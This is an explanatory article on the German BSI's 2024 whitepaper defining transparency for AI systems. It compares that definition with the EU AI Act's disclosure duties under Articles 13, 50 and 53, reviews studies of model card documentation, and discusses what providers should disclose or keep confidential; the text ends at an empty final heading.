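# The BSI whitepaper on the transparency of AI systems

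## What is the BSI whitepaper, and how does it define transparency?

*Transparency of AI Systems* is a short 2024 whitepaper from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, or BSI). The whitepaper defines transparency for AI systems, relates the definition to the European Union's AI Act, and weighs the benefits of transparency against its dangers.

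The BSI's interest in AI transparency grew out of its work on testing AI systems. The agency explains on its overview page *Artificial Intelligence* that security standards for conventional IT do not carry over directly to AI systems, so companies, public authorities and consumers have trouble judging whether a given system is secure enough for their purpose. In 2019 the BSI set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate work on test criteria, methods and tools. Since 2021 it has also had a site on the campus of Saarland University in Saarbrücken. Markus Kühn of the BSI reports in his slides *Internationale Kooperationen bei KI zur Bewältigung gemeinsamer Aufgaben* (2025) that about 30 people work there in two AI units, one on security in AI and the other on assessment methods and technical support for digital consumer protection.

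There are three versions of the paper. The German text is dated 1 July 2024, and the BSI published it on 5 August, according to datenrecht.ch, a Swiss site on data law. The agency's English page, *White paper Transparency of AI Systems* (2024), is dated 1 October. The third version is a shorter conference paper in English, *Transparency of AI Systems*. Oliver Müller, Veronika Lazar and Matthias Heck of the BSI in Saarbrücken wrote it for the practitioner track of SAIA 2024, a symposium on scaling up AI assessments held in Cologne on 30 September and 1 October. The conference paper contains the definition, a commentary on each part and the reasons for a new definition. It refers readers to the full version for the AI Act and for descriptions of the phases in a system's life.

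### The black box, and why explaining an output is a separate matter

Müller and colleagues write that most AI systems work as black boxes, meaning that an outsider sees only the inputs and outputs. The outputs often come without understandable reasons, so people without expert knowledge can hardly check them. Information about the system itself is also often poor or missing.

Explainability, meaning how far anyone can make the reasons for a particular output understandable, is different from transparency in the BSI's sense. *Nachvollziehbare KI* (2025), from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, gives the example of a bank customer who is refused a loan and may want to know which factors decided the outcome. That is a question of explainability. She may also want to know who built the scoring system, what data went into it and which kinds of applicant it handles badly. Those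 are questions of transparency, and the company behind the system could answer all of them without being able to explain a single decision. Conversely, a tool that finds cancer cells in medical images might highlight the regions behind each finding while its maker does not disclose the training data.

Other bodies tend to treat explainability as part of transparency. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency* (Genovesi, Haimerl et al., 2025), presented at the same Cologne symposium, compares seven standards, guidelines and laws and finds that six of them include the explanation of particular outputs under transparency. The BSI has practical reasons to keep the two somewhat separate. On its page about an earlier set of AI test criteria, the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, it says that how far explainability can be audited is an open question. In 2025 it published a separate whitepaper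 on after-the-fact explanation methods, and it questions whether such methods are reliable enough for assessment procedures or consumer protection. A provider can disclose other information, such as where its data came from, before these questions are settled.

This definition leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Müller and colleagues start with decisions that users cannot verify, and they hope that transparency will make decisions easier to trace. But even complete documentation of how a neural network was developed does not show why it rejected a particular applicant.

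### The definition and its six elements

Müller and colleagues define transparency as "the provision of information about the entire life cycle of an AI system" and about that system's ecosystem. Its purpose is to make it easier for all stakeholders to get the information they need to assess the system in light of their different needs and objectives. The English leaves it slightly unclear whether the ecosystem has a life cycle of its own. The German sentence, which Kühn reproduces, resolves this because it refers to information about the life cycle of the system and also about its ecosystem.

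The commentary divides the definition into six elements. For the first, the AI system, Müller and colleagues quote the AI Act, which describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. They also give the BSI's own definition, which expressly includes hardware. It covers software and hardware systems that use AI to behave "rationally" in the physical or digital world and act with some autonomy towards goals. The range is deliberately wide, including old-fashioned expert systems, neural networks, chatbots and components that run unseen in the background of existing software. Some of these systems only make recommendations to a human who decides, while others carry out their decisions themselves.

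The ecosystem is the context in which the system is developed, deployed and operated. It includes the provider (such as its location and contact details), the development process and the entire supply chain. Müller and colleagues justify including the ecosystem by pointing to dependency. If a company develops and runs a system outside the European Union, a customer has reason to ask about the level of IT security and data protection there, which a description of the model alone would not cover.

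The third element, information, has to meet two conditions. Someone must disclose it and make it accessible, and it must be relevant and suitable for learning about the system. A provider that gives customers large numbers of files they cannot use would presumably fail the second condition.

For the life cycle the authors credit the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary of AI terms, with six phases:

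- planning and conception
- design, development and validation
- commissioning and application
- continuous evaluation
- system updates
- decommissioning

The BSI includes retirement as the last phase of the life cycle. Of the seven documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared, only ISO/IEC 22989 clearly extends transparency to this phase, and even there they found no concrete measures. They suggest that one measure could be documenting that the operator has deleted all data and learned features. The version of the OECD's life cycle that they quote stops at operation and monitoring. The OECD has since added retirement in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), revised in May 2024, so the BSI is now less unusual in including it.

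The element "needs and objectives" keeps the definition open more than any other. Müller and colleagues state that transparency aims to provide whatever lets a given stakeholder make an assessment, rather than access to specific pieces of information. What they assess depends on the stakeholder and the situation.

The BSI whitepaper defines stakeholders as all parties who interact with a system or are affected by it, directly or indirectly. Someone who neither provides nor uses a system is a passive stakeholder if its results affect them. The whitepaper lists consumers and users, experts, developers, companies and other organisations, and third parties, and notes that the list is not complete.

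### One definition, different demands

The whitepaper gives a single definition of transparency, although the BSI describes it as defining transparency "for different stakeholders". The kind of information needed to judge the system, and the level of detail, vary between these groups.

Suppose a software firm takes a model that someone else trained, builds a system on it that ranks job applications, and sells that system to an employer. The firm's developers need to know where the training, validation and test data came from, how they were collected and whether they contain bias. They also need security-relevant information about the base model because, Müller and colleagues argue, systems built on it inherit both its weaknesses and any lack of transparency about it.

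The employer, who operates the system, has to decide whether it suits the purpose. A list of capabilities is not enough for this decision, and the BSI whitepaper says providers must also analyse and disclose a system's limits. An employer would also want to know whether the output discriminates and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The recruiter who works with the rankings every day mainly needs to know when to distrust them.

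The applicant does not use the system but may have the most to lose. Müller and colleagues want information from the ecosystem to show affected third parties how to assert their rights if they suffer damage. For an applicant, the name and address of the responsible company may therefore be more useful than any description of the model's architecture.

The BSI's English text and the English text of the AI Act use the word "operator" differently. Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for private purposes. The German word for deployer is *Betreiber*. The Bundestag research paper *Transparenz- und Erklärbarkeitsanforderungen der KI-Verordnung und der Datenschutzgrundverordnung beim Einsatz von KI* (2025), for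 instance, divides the duties for high-risk systems into those of the *Anbieter* (provider) and those of the *Betreiber*. The BSI's "operator" is probably a literal translation of *Betreiber*.

In the English text of the Act, however, "operator" is a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, as Genovesi and colleagues point out in a footnote. The BSI's phrase "providers and operators" therefore means "providers and deployers" in the Act's terms. In the hiring example, the software firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The applicant and a person who chats with a bot at home are neither, but the BSI counts both as stakeholders.

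### Where the definition comes from

Müller and colleagues name two sources. One is the OECD's 2019 recommendation, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. According to Digital Watch's summary, *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations*, its transparency principle calls for transparency and responsible disclosure so that people can understand outcomes and challenge them. The May 2024 revision gives more detail on what this involves, including information on a system's capabilities and limitations. The OECD's definition of stakeholders covers all organisations and individuals "involved in, or affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly", which is very close to the BSI's.

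The OECD's principle tells "AI actors", the people and organisations with an active role in a system's life cycle, to provide the information. The BSI, by contrast, defines transparency as "the provision of information" without specifying who must provide it. For certain systems, the AI Act requires named parties to do so.

The other source is the agency's own *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021), a voluntary set of minimum security criteria for cloud services that use machine learning. An independent auditor examines a cloud provider against criteria for robustness, data quality, bias and other areas across the service's life, and writes a report. The BSI stresses that a report does not by itself make a service suitable. Customers have to read it, judge whether the service is secure enough for their own application, and bear the remaining risk.

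The whitepaper keeps that division of labour, in which one side discloses information and each stakeholder weighs it. But the AIC4 was written for professional customers who carry out risk analyses anyway, with an auditor between them and the provider. The whitepaper extends the arrangement to consumers and bystanders, and its definition includes no auditor. A job applicant can hardly use a technical report the way a company's security department can.

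### Did the world need another definition?

Müller and colleagues acknowledge the objection that many definitions of transparency already existed. They take the number of definitions as a sign that requirements vary with the stakeholder and the field of application. The BSI wanted a generic basis for its future work that would serve broad groups of people. Müller and colleagues argue that AI changes so fast that an overly specific definition may soon lose its validity, so theirs is "as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible". It should be easy to understand and cover everything relevant, while leaving room for individual interpretation. They also wanted a holistic approach that includes the provider and the supply chain.

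The comparison by Genovesi and colleagues is a good test of these reasons because it covers seven documents the BSI might have used instead. These were the AI Act, the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, ISO/IEC 22989, an OECD framework for classifying AI systems (not the recommendation the BSI cites), a specification from the German engineering association VDE, a guideline from the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, and IEEE 7000, a general standard for ethical system design. The researchers answered 24 questions about each document with "yes", "no" or "unclear", such as whether it links transparency to training data or names affected non-users as an audience. At least two researchers analysed each document, and the wider group settled disagreements.

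Genovesi and colleagues found that no two of the seven documents they compared had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. In their results table, all seven documents get a "yes" on only five of the 24 questions, and 25 of the 168 answers are "unclear". It is unclear whether three of the documents, the OECD framework, the VDE specification and the Fraunhofer guideline, define transparency at all. The BSI was therefore right that it could not simply adopt an agreed definition. As Genovesi and colleagues acknowledge, the study was a pilot with a small selection of texts, and its ratings involved interpretation, but the method is unlikely to explain such wide disagreement.

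The argument from technical change also has support. Most of the documents date from 2019 to 2022, and most assume that a single manufacturer makes the whole system. Only the AI Act explicitly addresses the now common case in which one company builds a general-purpose model, able to do many different tasks, and another builds a product on it. The BSI's definition covers that case by including the supply chain, without mentioning such models. The agency had also faced the problem of technical change in its own work. It wrote its AIC4 catalogue with certain techniques in mind, including deep neural networks, and concedes that other methods, such as reinforcement learning, would require adaptations. It has since decided not to update the catalogue while international work on test criteria is still changing.

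The two papers differ on the remedy. Genovesi and colleagues conclude that the variety of notions arguably hinders a shared understanding, and they call for precise definitions with criteria that people can apply. The BSI also wants a common understanding, but it offers a definition that each stakeholder may interpret individually, so everyone can agree to it and still disagree about any particular system.

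Genovesi and colleagues did not rate the BSI's paper, but their questions show where its definition of transparency is strong and where it is vague. The definition clearly covers development, operation and retirement, calls for disclosing limits, and includes developers, users and affected non-users. It leaves unclear whether a provider must reveal the weights (the numerical values that a model acquires in training) and whether the ecosystem includes the provider's business interests, such as a health app's plan to sell predictions to insurers.

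### Can a system fail the definition?

In clear cases, the whitepaper's definition of transparency can be applied without a threshold. A provider that publishes nothing about where its system comes from, or stops providing information once the system is on the market, does not provide information about the entire life cycle and the ecosystem.

Most real cases lie in between, and the definition is of little help there because it sets no minimum amount of information or level of detail. One could try to turn its second sentence into an empirical test by giving a stakeholder the available information and seeing whether that person can make the assessment they need. But the result would hold only for that stakeholder and that purpose. The same system could pass for the developer and fail for the job applicant, and the definition contains no rule for combining the two results. A provider accused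 of opacity could also always reply that the complainant's needs are unusual.

Müller and colleagues present the definition as a first step and a basis for later work, and they call the establishment of transparency criteria "indispensable". They also worry about what they call pseudo-transparency, where a company markets an opaque system as transparent, and they suggest an official label with verifiable criteria as a remedy. This risk makes the lack of criteria more pressing, because a company could disclose a lot of harmless material and claim to satisfy the definition, and the definition alone would not be enough to prove it wrong.

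Standards bodies have been working on the missing detail. According to *Information technology* (2025), from the German standards institute DIN, ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy of information elements and relates each one to the objectives of different stakeholders. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-2, goes further. According to VDE, it contains requirements for the transparency of AI systems, as well as terms and guidelines. An assessor can check whether a system meets a requirement.

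## How does the paper relate to the EU AI Act's transparency duties?

Müller and colleagues call their definition "compliant with the transparency requirements in the EU AI Act". A definition cannot comply with a law in the way a product can, so they presumably mean that whatever the Act requires a company to disclose also counts as transparency in the BSI's sense. But a company can satisfy the definition and still break the Act, for example by publishing a thorough description of its chatbot on its website but designing the chatbot so that people do not learn at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a machine.

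The whitepaper is not legally binding, so no authority can fine a company for falling short of its definition of transparency. It could become binding only indirectly, for instance if a customer wrote its terms into a purchase contract. The binding rules are in the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in June 2024. According to Müller and colleagues, the full whitepaper sets out the minimum information that providers and operators of certain systems must disclose.

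### The articles behind the whitepaper

The conference version cites two articles of the Act, Article 3 for the definition of an AI system and Article 50 for duties on systems such as emotion recognition. According to datenrecht.ch, the full whitepaper refers in particular to Article 13, on high-risk systems, and Article 53, on general-purpose models. The site adds Article 50 as one of several other provisions that serve transparency, so it is unclear from its summary how much the full whitepaper covers that article.

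The Act also describes transparency in general terms, in recital 27. This description covers traceability and explainability, making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system, informing deployers of the system's capabilities and limitations, and informing affected people of their rights. The BSI's definition includes most of this, but not explainability.

The German text appeared eleven days before the EU's Official Journal published the Act, so it also predates the Commission's guidelines, the codes of practice and a 2026 amendment that moved several deadlines.

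### Article 13: instructions for the deployer

Article 13 applies to high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates more heavily than others. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring.

The provider must give the deployer instructions for use that identify the provider and state the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people, what input data it needs, and relevant facts about the training data. The provider must also describe the human oversight measures, the system's hardware needs, expected lifetime and maintenance, and how to collect and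 read its logs. VDE advises providers to tailor all this to the deployer's technical capacity.

datenrecht.ch points out a quirk in the drafting. Article 16, which lists the provider's obligations, does not mention handing over instructions, and the link to the provider comes from the Act's definition of "instructions for use". Little seems to turn on this, because Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting every requirement in the section that contains Article 13.

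The technical documentation required by Article 11 is separate from the instructions and much larger. Annex IV lists its contents, which include design choices, system architecture, the origin and preparation of training data, any pre-trained components from other firms, test reports, risk management and a copy of the instructions. Its readers are national authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that assess some products before sale. Ordinary customers have no right to see it under Article 11. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal network regulator, also covers the two duties in separate chapters of a paper on the Act.

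A complete Annex IV file kept in the provider's archive may therefore satisfy Article 11 without counting as transparency in the BSI's sense, because it gives the employer or the job applicant no information to assess.

### Article 50: telling people that AI is involved

Article 50 covers people who meet an AI system or its output, whether or not the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) divide it into four duties:

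- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate or manipulate images, video, audio or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial.
- Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

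Most of the duties have exceptions for certain law enforcement uses. Text also needs no label if someone holds editorial responsibility for it and it has undergone human review or editorial control. All required information must reach people clearly, no later than when they first encounter the system or its output.

A provider can leave out the chatbot notice if it is obvious that the user is talking to an AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that this must be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well-informed and observant. The Commission wants this exception to be read narrowly. It also limits the duty to systems designed for a genuine two-way exchange, so the duty doesn't cover software that works only in the background.

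Article 50 mostly requires that people be told a fact and leaves them to draw their own conclusions. A shop that uses emotion recognition must tell visitors that the system is operating but, according to the Commission, not what its purpose is. The BSI's definition sets a more demanding aim, because a visitor can hardly assess a system without knowing what it is for.

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But they carry more weight than the BSI's whitepaper, because the Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines and member states must take them into account when setting their rules on penalties. The Commission approved the text on 20 July 2026 but left formal adoption until all the translations were ready, according to its covering communication (European Commission, 2026). The download page for the *Guidelines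 on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) now offers the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

### Article 53: from the model maker to the system builder

Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must give documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. The documentation must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the technical means needed for integration. The provider must also describe the data used for training, testing and validation, including its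 type, provenance and curation.

This duty leaves intellectual property and trade secrets protected. Article 53 also requires providers to keep more detailed documentation, set out in Annex XI, for the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and to publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. They must still publish the training summary.

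A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form that shows which items are for the AI Office, which for national authorities and which for downstream providers. Signatories also commit to answering a downstream provider's request for further necessary information within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. Model makers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but signing it does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

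The Commission's second code, on AI-generated content, covers the marking and labelling duties in Article 50. It concerns what a system shows to people exposed to its output, while the transparency chapter for general-purpose models mainly concerns documents exchanged between companies and authorities.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect first, on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026.

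Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. This extension did not cover the chatbot notice or the deployers' duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 13 does not apply yet. Under the original timetable, the duties for systems on the Annex III list would have started in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, and moved the date for high-risk systems connected to regulated products to 2 August 2028. They cited delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities. The National Law Review fairly warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause, since much of the Act already applies.

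The exemption for systems already on the market may matter more than the postponement itself. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore be using a recruitment tool in 2029 that has never had Article 13 instructions.

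### A recruitment tool with a chat window

Suppose the hiring software described earlier, built on another company's general-purpose model, also has a chat window where applicants answer questions about their experience. Annex III lists ranking applicants, so the tool is high-risk. The Act then requires the following disclosures.

| Who discloses | What | To whom | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|---|
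| Model maker | Annex XII documentation | Software firm | Since August 2025; older models from August 2027 |
| Model maker | Summary of training content | The public | Since August 2025; older models from August 2027 |
| Model maker | Annex XI documentation, on request | AI Office and national authorities | Since August 2025; older models from August 2027 |
| Software firm | Notice that the chat partner is an AI system | Applicants | Since August 2026 |
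| Software firm | Machine-readable marks in the chat text | Anyone with a tool to detect them | Since August 2026; older systems since December 2026 |
| Software firm | Article 13 instructions for use | Employer | From December 2027 |
| Software firm | Annex IV technical file | National authorities | From December 2027 |
| Employer | Notice that a high-risk system helps to decide | Applicants | From December 2027 |
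| Employer | Notice of the system's use at work | Affected staff and their representatives | From December 2027 |

The software firm is responsible for the chat notice even though the employer runs the tool, because Article 50 treats the notice as part of the tool's design. If the bot introduces itself as "Lena from HR", the firm can hardly argue that it is obviously an AI. The chatbot duty does not cover the ranking that follows, because the ranking runs in the background. The numbers it produces probably need no marking either, since the Commission excludes short sequences of numbers, symbols or letters.

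The applicant must be told that she is chatting with a machine, but the AI Act's duty to tell her that a machine also helps decide on her application does not start until December 2027. EU data protection law may already entitle her to that information, particularly if the decision is fully automated.

Two other provisions would help an applicant, though their timing is unclear. When a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 49 requires the software firm to register the tool in a public EU database, with its name, contact details and electronic instructions for use. The amendment did not postpone either article, but both depend on the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which start only in December 2027. An applicant would probably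 struggle to rely on them before then.

The amendment also strengthened companies' duties to share information with each other. From December 2027, the model maker and the software firm must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. If the employer later modifies the tool substantially and so becomes a provider itself, the software firm must give the employer sufficient technical documentation and tell it about known limitations and failure modes.

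The Act prohibits emotion inference in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices extend the ban to recruitment. If the software firm added a feature that inferred applicants' feelings from their faces, the employer could not make it lawful by informing applicants under Article 50.

### What the BSI definition would add

The applicant would gain most from the BSI's definition. Article 13 requires the software firm to tell the employer, where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups, such as older applicants. Under the BSI's definition, the applicant should also have access to information that lets her judge this, in a form she can use. The public database may eventually give her the instructions, but the firm will have written them for a personnel department. The BSI also wants her to know how she can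 assert her rights, but neither the chat notice nor the employer's notice has to cover this in any detail.

Under the BSI's definition, the employer should also be able to find out whose model the tool uses. Article 13 requires the software firm to identify itself to the employer but does not expressly require it to name the model maker. The firm has to record its use of a third party's model in the Annex IV file, which goes to the authorities.

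The BSI's definition also covers the end of the system's life. The Article 13 instructions must state the tool's expected lifetime and the maintenance it needs, but they do not have to explain what happens to applicants' data, or to anything the tool has learned from it, when the employer switches the tool off.

The whitepaper and the Act differ most on systems outside the Act's categories. Even in recruitment, a tool that only converts CVs into a common format can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does no profiling and poses no significant risk, although the provider must document that judgement and register the tool. Other systems affect people but fall outside Articles 13, 50 and 53. For example, a telephone company might use software to predict which callers are most profitable and answer them first. If the software neither talks to callers nor generates content, none of the three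 articles requires the company to tell them about it. The BSI's definition counts the callers kept waiting as stakeholders, but whether they are told about the system depends on the company's choice or on other laws.

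## What does the paper advise disclosing, and what should stay confidential?

Where the law leaves a company free to choose, the company still has to decide what to publish about its system and what to keep to itself. Müller and colleagues give advice on both, scattered through their discussion of the benefits and dangers of transparency. They want stakeholders to have access to:

- the system's limitations as well as its capabilities
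- the origin, collection and possible bias of the training, validation and test data
- all safety-critical information about any existing model inside the product
- the provider's identity, location and contact details
- who is responsible if the system causes damage, and how affected people can assert their rights

The conference version gives its guidance in prose, without a template, checklist or order of priority, so a developer who wants to follow it has to work out how much detail each item needs. For example, Müller and colleagues want developers to know whether data are "free of bias", but hardly any real dataset is, and a provider that simply declares its data unbiased tells its customers very little. The firm selling the hiring tool would do better to state how many of the applications in its training data came from women or from people over 50, and how often the tool misjudges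 each group. A later BSI whitepaper sets out concrete steps for detecting and reducing bias, according to CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems*.

Müller and colleagues also recommend "transparency by design", meaning that developers plan for disclosure from the start. They expect this to prevent inconsistencies within the development team, reduce errors and shorten training, though they give no figures. Planning early also helps because a firm that did not record where it got its data in 2023 may be unable to find out in 2026.

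In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) turn similar advice into three linked templates, for data, models and applications, so that each team documents only its own part and refers to the others for the rest. They treat each version of a document as a fixed record, so a reader can reconstruct what the system was like at an earlier date. But they designed the templates to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and a job applicant would find most of the contents hard to use.

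There is evidence that prose guidance alone leaves documentation inconsistent. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 model cards, the documentation pages that accompany models on Hugging Face. They counted 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them. They conclude that prose guidance alone doesn't correct such inconsistencies and that voluntary guidelines create weak incentives. This criticism applies to the BSI's current advice, although the agency presents its whitepaper as groundwork for criteria.

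### How disclosure is supposed to help

Müller and colleagues expect transparency to make decisions easier to trace, expose faults earlier and help people exercise their rights. Suppose a recruiter notices that the hiring tool ranks everyone with a foreign degree near the bottom. If the documentation shows that the firm never tested the tool on foreign degrees, she can recognise a gap in the tool instead of drawing a conclusion about the applicants. If it also names a responsible person, she can report the problem to someone able to act on it, so the firm can respond sooner and limit the damage. Applicants also learn where to complain, though disclosure doesn't give them a legal claim.

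The whitepaper's most persuasive argument is that reused models pass on their weaknesses and their opacity. A software firm that reuses a model can't fix a flaw, or tell its customers where the training data came from, unless someone has given it that information. Müller and colleagues see a related risk in AI tools that write code for new systems.

Inheritance can also come from a model that is not part of the product. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or use another model's judgments as training feedback. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "hidden heritage". Developers rarely disclose these influences in a standard form, so a company further down the chain can't tell whether a model's refusals of certain requests, for example, came from another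 model. An inventory of the product's components would not show these influences unless it also recorded how each model was trained.

The software firm can still counter inherited risk by filtering the model's output, retraining the model or restricting its use. But it has to know about a weakness before it can choose a countermeasure, which is the best reason for the BSI to insist on information about underlying models.

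### Do people prefer well-documented models?

Müller and colleagues also suggest that transparency promotes acceptance. They write that "initial publications" show higher download numbers for transparent models, which could indicate better acceptance among developers. They cite one study, by Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*

Liang and colleagues analysed 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111, about 43%, had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, while 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards, and 39% of them discussed limitations.

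These figures do not show that documentation attracts users. A popular model may have a better card because a well-staffed company published it, or because its many users asked questions. Liang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment on 42 popular models that had no card or a card of at most 100 words. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote detailed new cards for them, averaging about 600 words, and the team uploaded these in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. For each batch, they measured how average weekly downloads changed between the three weeks before the upload and the three weeks after. They then compared this change with that in a control group drawn from 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

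| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (95% interval −1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) | No significant change |

The clear result thus rests on 16 models, and the larger batch shows no effect. Liang and colleagues point out that the sample was small and suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, and by the dates they give, the three weeks after the second upload included it too, so the holiday can hardly explain why the batches differed.

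Even the 29% would be weak support for the BSI's point. A detailed card can include instructions for running the model, so downloads may have risen because the model became easier to use, whatever the card said about its risks. The study also measured what developers did over a few weeks, which is little evidence of whether consumers trust a finished product. More acceptance is also not always a good sign. The BSI wants people to judge whether a system suits them, so an honest account of a poor system should discourage some of them from using it. Müller and colleagues allow for this when they speak of trust that rests on a correct assessment, but download counts don't show whether people's trust is of that kind.

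Newer studies lend little support to the acceptance argument. Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card, but download numbers explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords the documentation contained. This suggests that, among widely used models, those with more safety documentation are not downloaded more. The finding doesn't refute Liang and colleagues, because keywords are a crude measure of quality and the sample included only popular models.

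A model can also have a card that contains little useful information. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used an automatic tool to turn the public information on 97,940 Hugging Face models into structured records. The model-card part of the records was on average 19.5% complete. About 17% of the records documented limitations, close to the share Liang and colleagues found in 2022, though the methods differ. All or nearly all of the records had a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions had substantive content instead of a placeholder. The tool may have caused some of these gaps, since a few fields were empty for every model.

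Large developers have not become steadily more open either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores these companies out of 100, and the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. It suggests that major companies may want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If disclosure reliably won customers, that incentive should be stronger.

### What disclosure can give away

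Müller and colleagues call transparency "a double-edged sword". Information about how a system works or was built can reveal new ways to attack it. Someone who knows a system's limitations can also deliberately push it into situations where it fails. This second danger is awkward for the BSI because limitations are what it most wants providers to disclose.

Limiting the level of detail can partly reconcile disclosure with security, though Müller and colleagues do not spell this out. The hiring firm could say that its tool often misreads two-column CVs. Applicants can act on that, and an attacker gains little. If the firm has discovered that a certain hidden phrase moves any CV to the top of the list, it can tell employers that the ranking can be manipulated and what to check, without publishing the phrase. Some cases will be harder, because a precise enough warning can show attackers how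 to exploit the weakness.

The other dangers come from whoever supplies the information. People tend to trust a provider that appears open, and an attacker can exploit this trust with false information, for example by describing a safety-critical application as harmless. A company that practices pseudo-transparency exploits the same trust to sell a product. More disclosure does not protect against either if readers can't check it.

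### Who decides what someone needs to know?

To limit the risk of attack, Müller and colleagues recommend a rule modelled on data minimisation in EU data protection law. A provider should disclose "as much information as necessary, but no more than strictly required". For each use case, the provider should work out which information a stakeholder needs to make a decision and which is irrelevant. The BSI wants a "need-to-know" principle for safety-critical facts in particular.

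Need-to-know can be reconciled with a definition that calls for giving all stakeholders information about the entire life cycle, if it is read as describing only how to tailor that information. The definition ties information to the assessment that each stakeholder wants to make. The employer needs the error rates and the applicant needs to know how to complain, but neither needs the source code.

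The reconciliation works well for closed groups. A software firm can give an employer sensitive test results under a confidentiality agreement, and the AI Act already sends different documents to authorities, business customers and the public. It works less well for consumers and bystanders, because anything a provider tells all of them is effectively public and attackers can read it too. The provider therefore has to choose between publishing safety-critical facts and keeping them secret, and the people with the least power over the system are the most likely to go uninformed.

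People also find it hard to ask for information they don't know exists. An applicant who has never heard that the tool performs badly on career breaks won't explain why she needs the figures. Müller and colleagues leave each stakeholder to weigh the information provided, but she can't take those figures into account if she hasn't received them.

The BSI whitepaper does not say who settles a disagreement over what to disclose. In practice the provider will usually decide, because it holds the information, and it may have commercial reasons to call an embarrassing fact security-sensitive. The comparison with data protection is weak here, because data minimisation protects people by restraining the organisation that collects their data, while the same rule applied to disclosure gives the organisation a reason to say less. It would be fairer to make the provider justify each refusal to someone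 independent who could see the withheld material, such as an authority or an auditor bound to secrecy. Even a public note of which category of information the provider has withheld would let outsiders question the decision.

The BSI suggests an official label as a remedy for false claims. Such a label could spare consumers from reading technical documents, but only if somebody checks that the information is true as well as present. The placeholders that Erfan and colleagues found show how easily a completed form can contain almost no information. The checks would also have to continue after the sale, since an update can make the documentation wrong. DIN (2026) has issued a German edition of the international transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792. It could give the label's criteria a common vocabulary, but it does not settle how much a provider must disclose to earn the label.

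### Why explanations are no substitute

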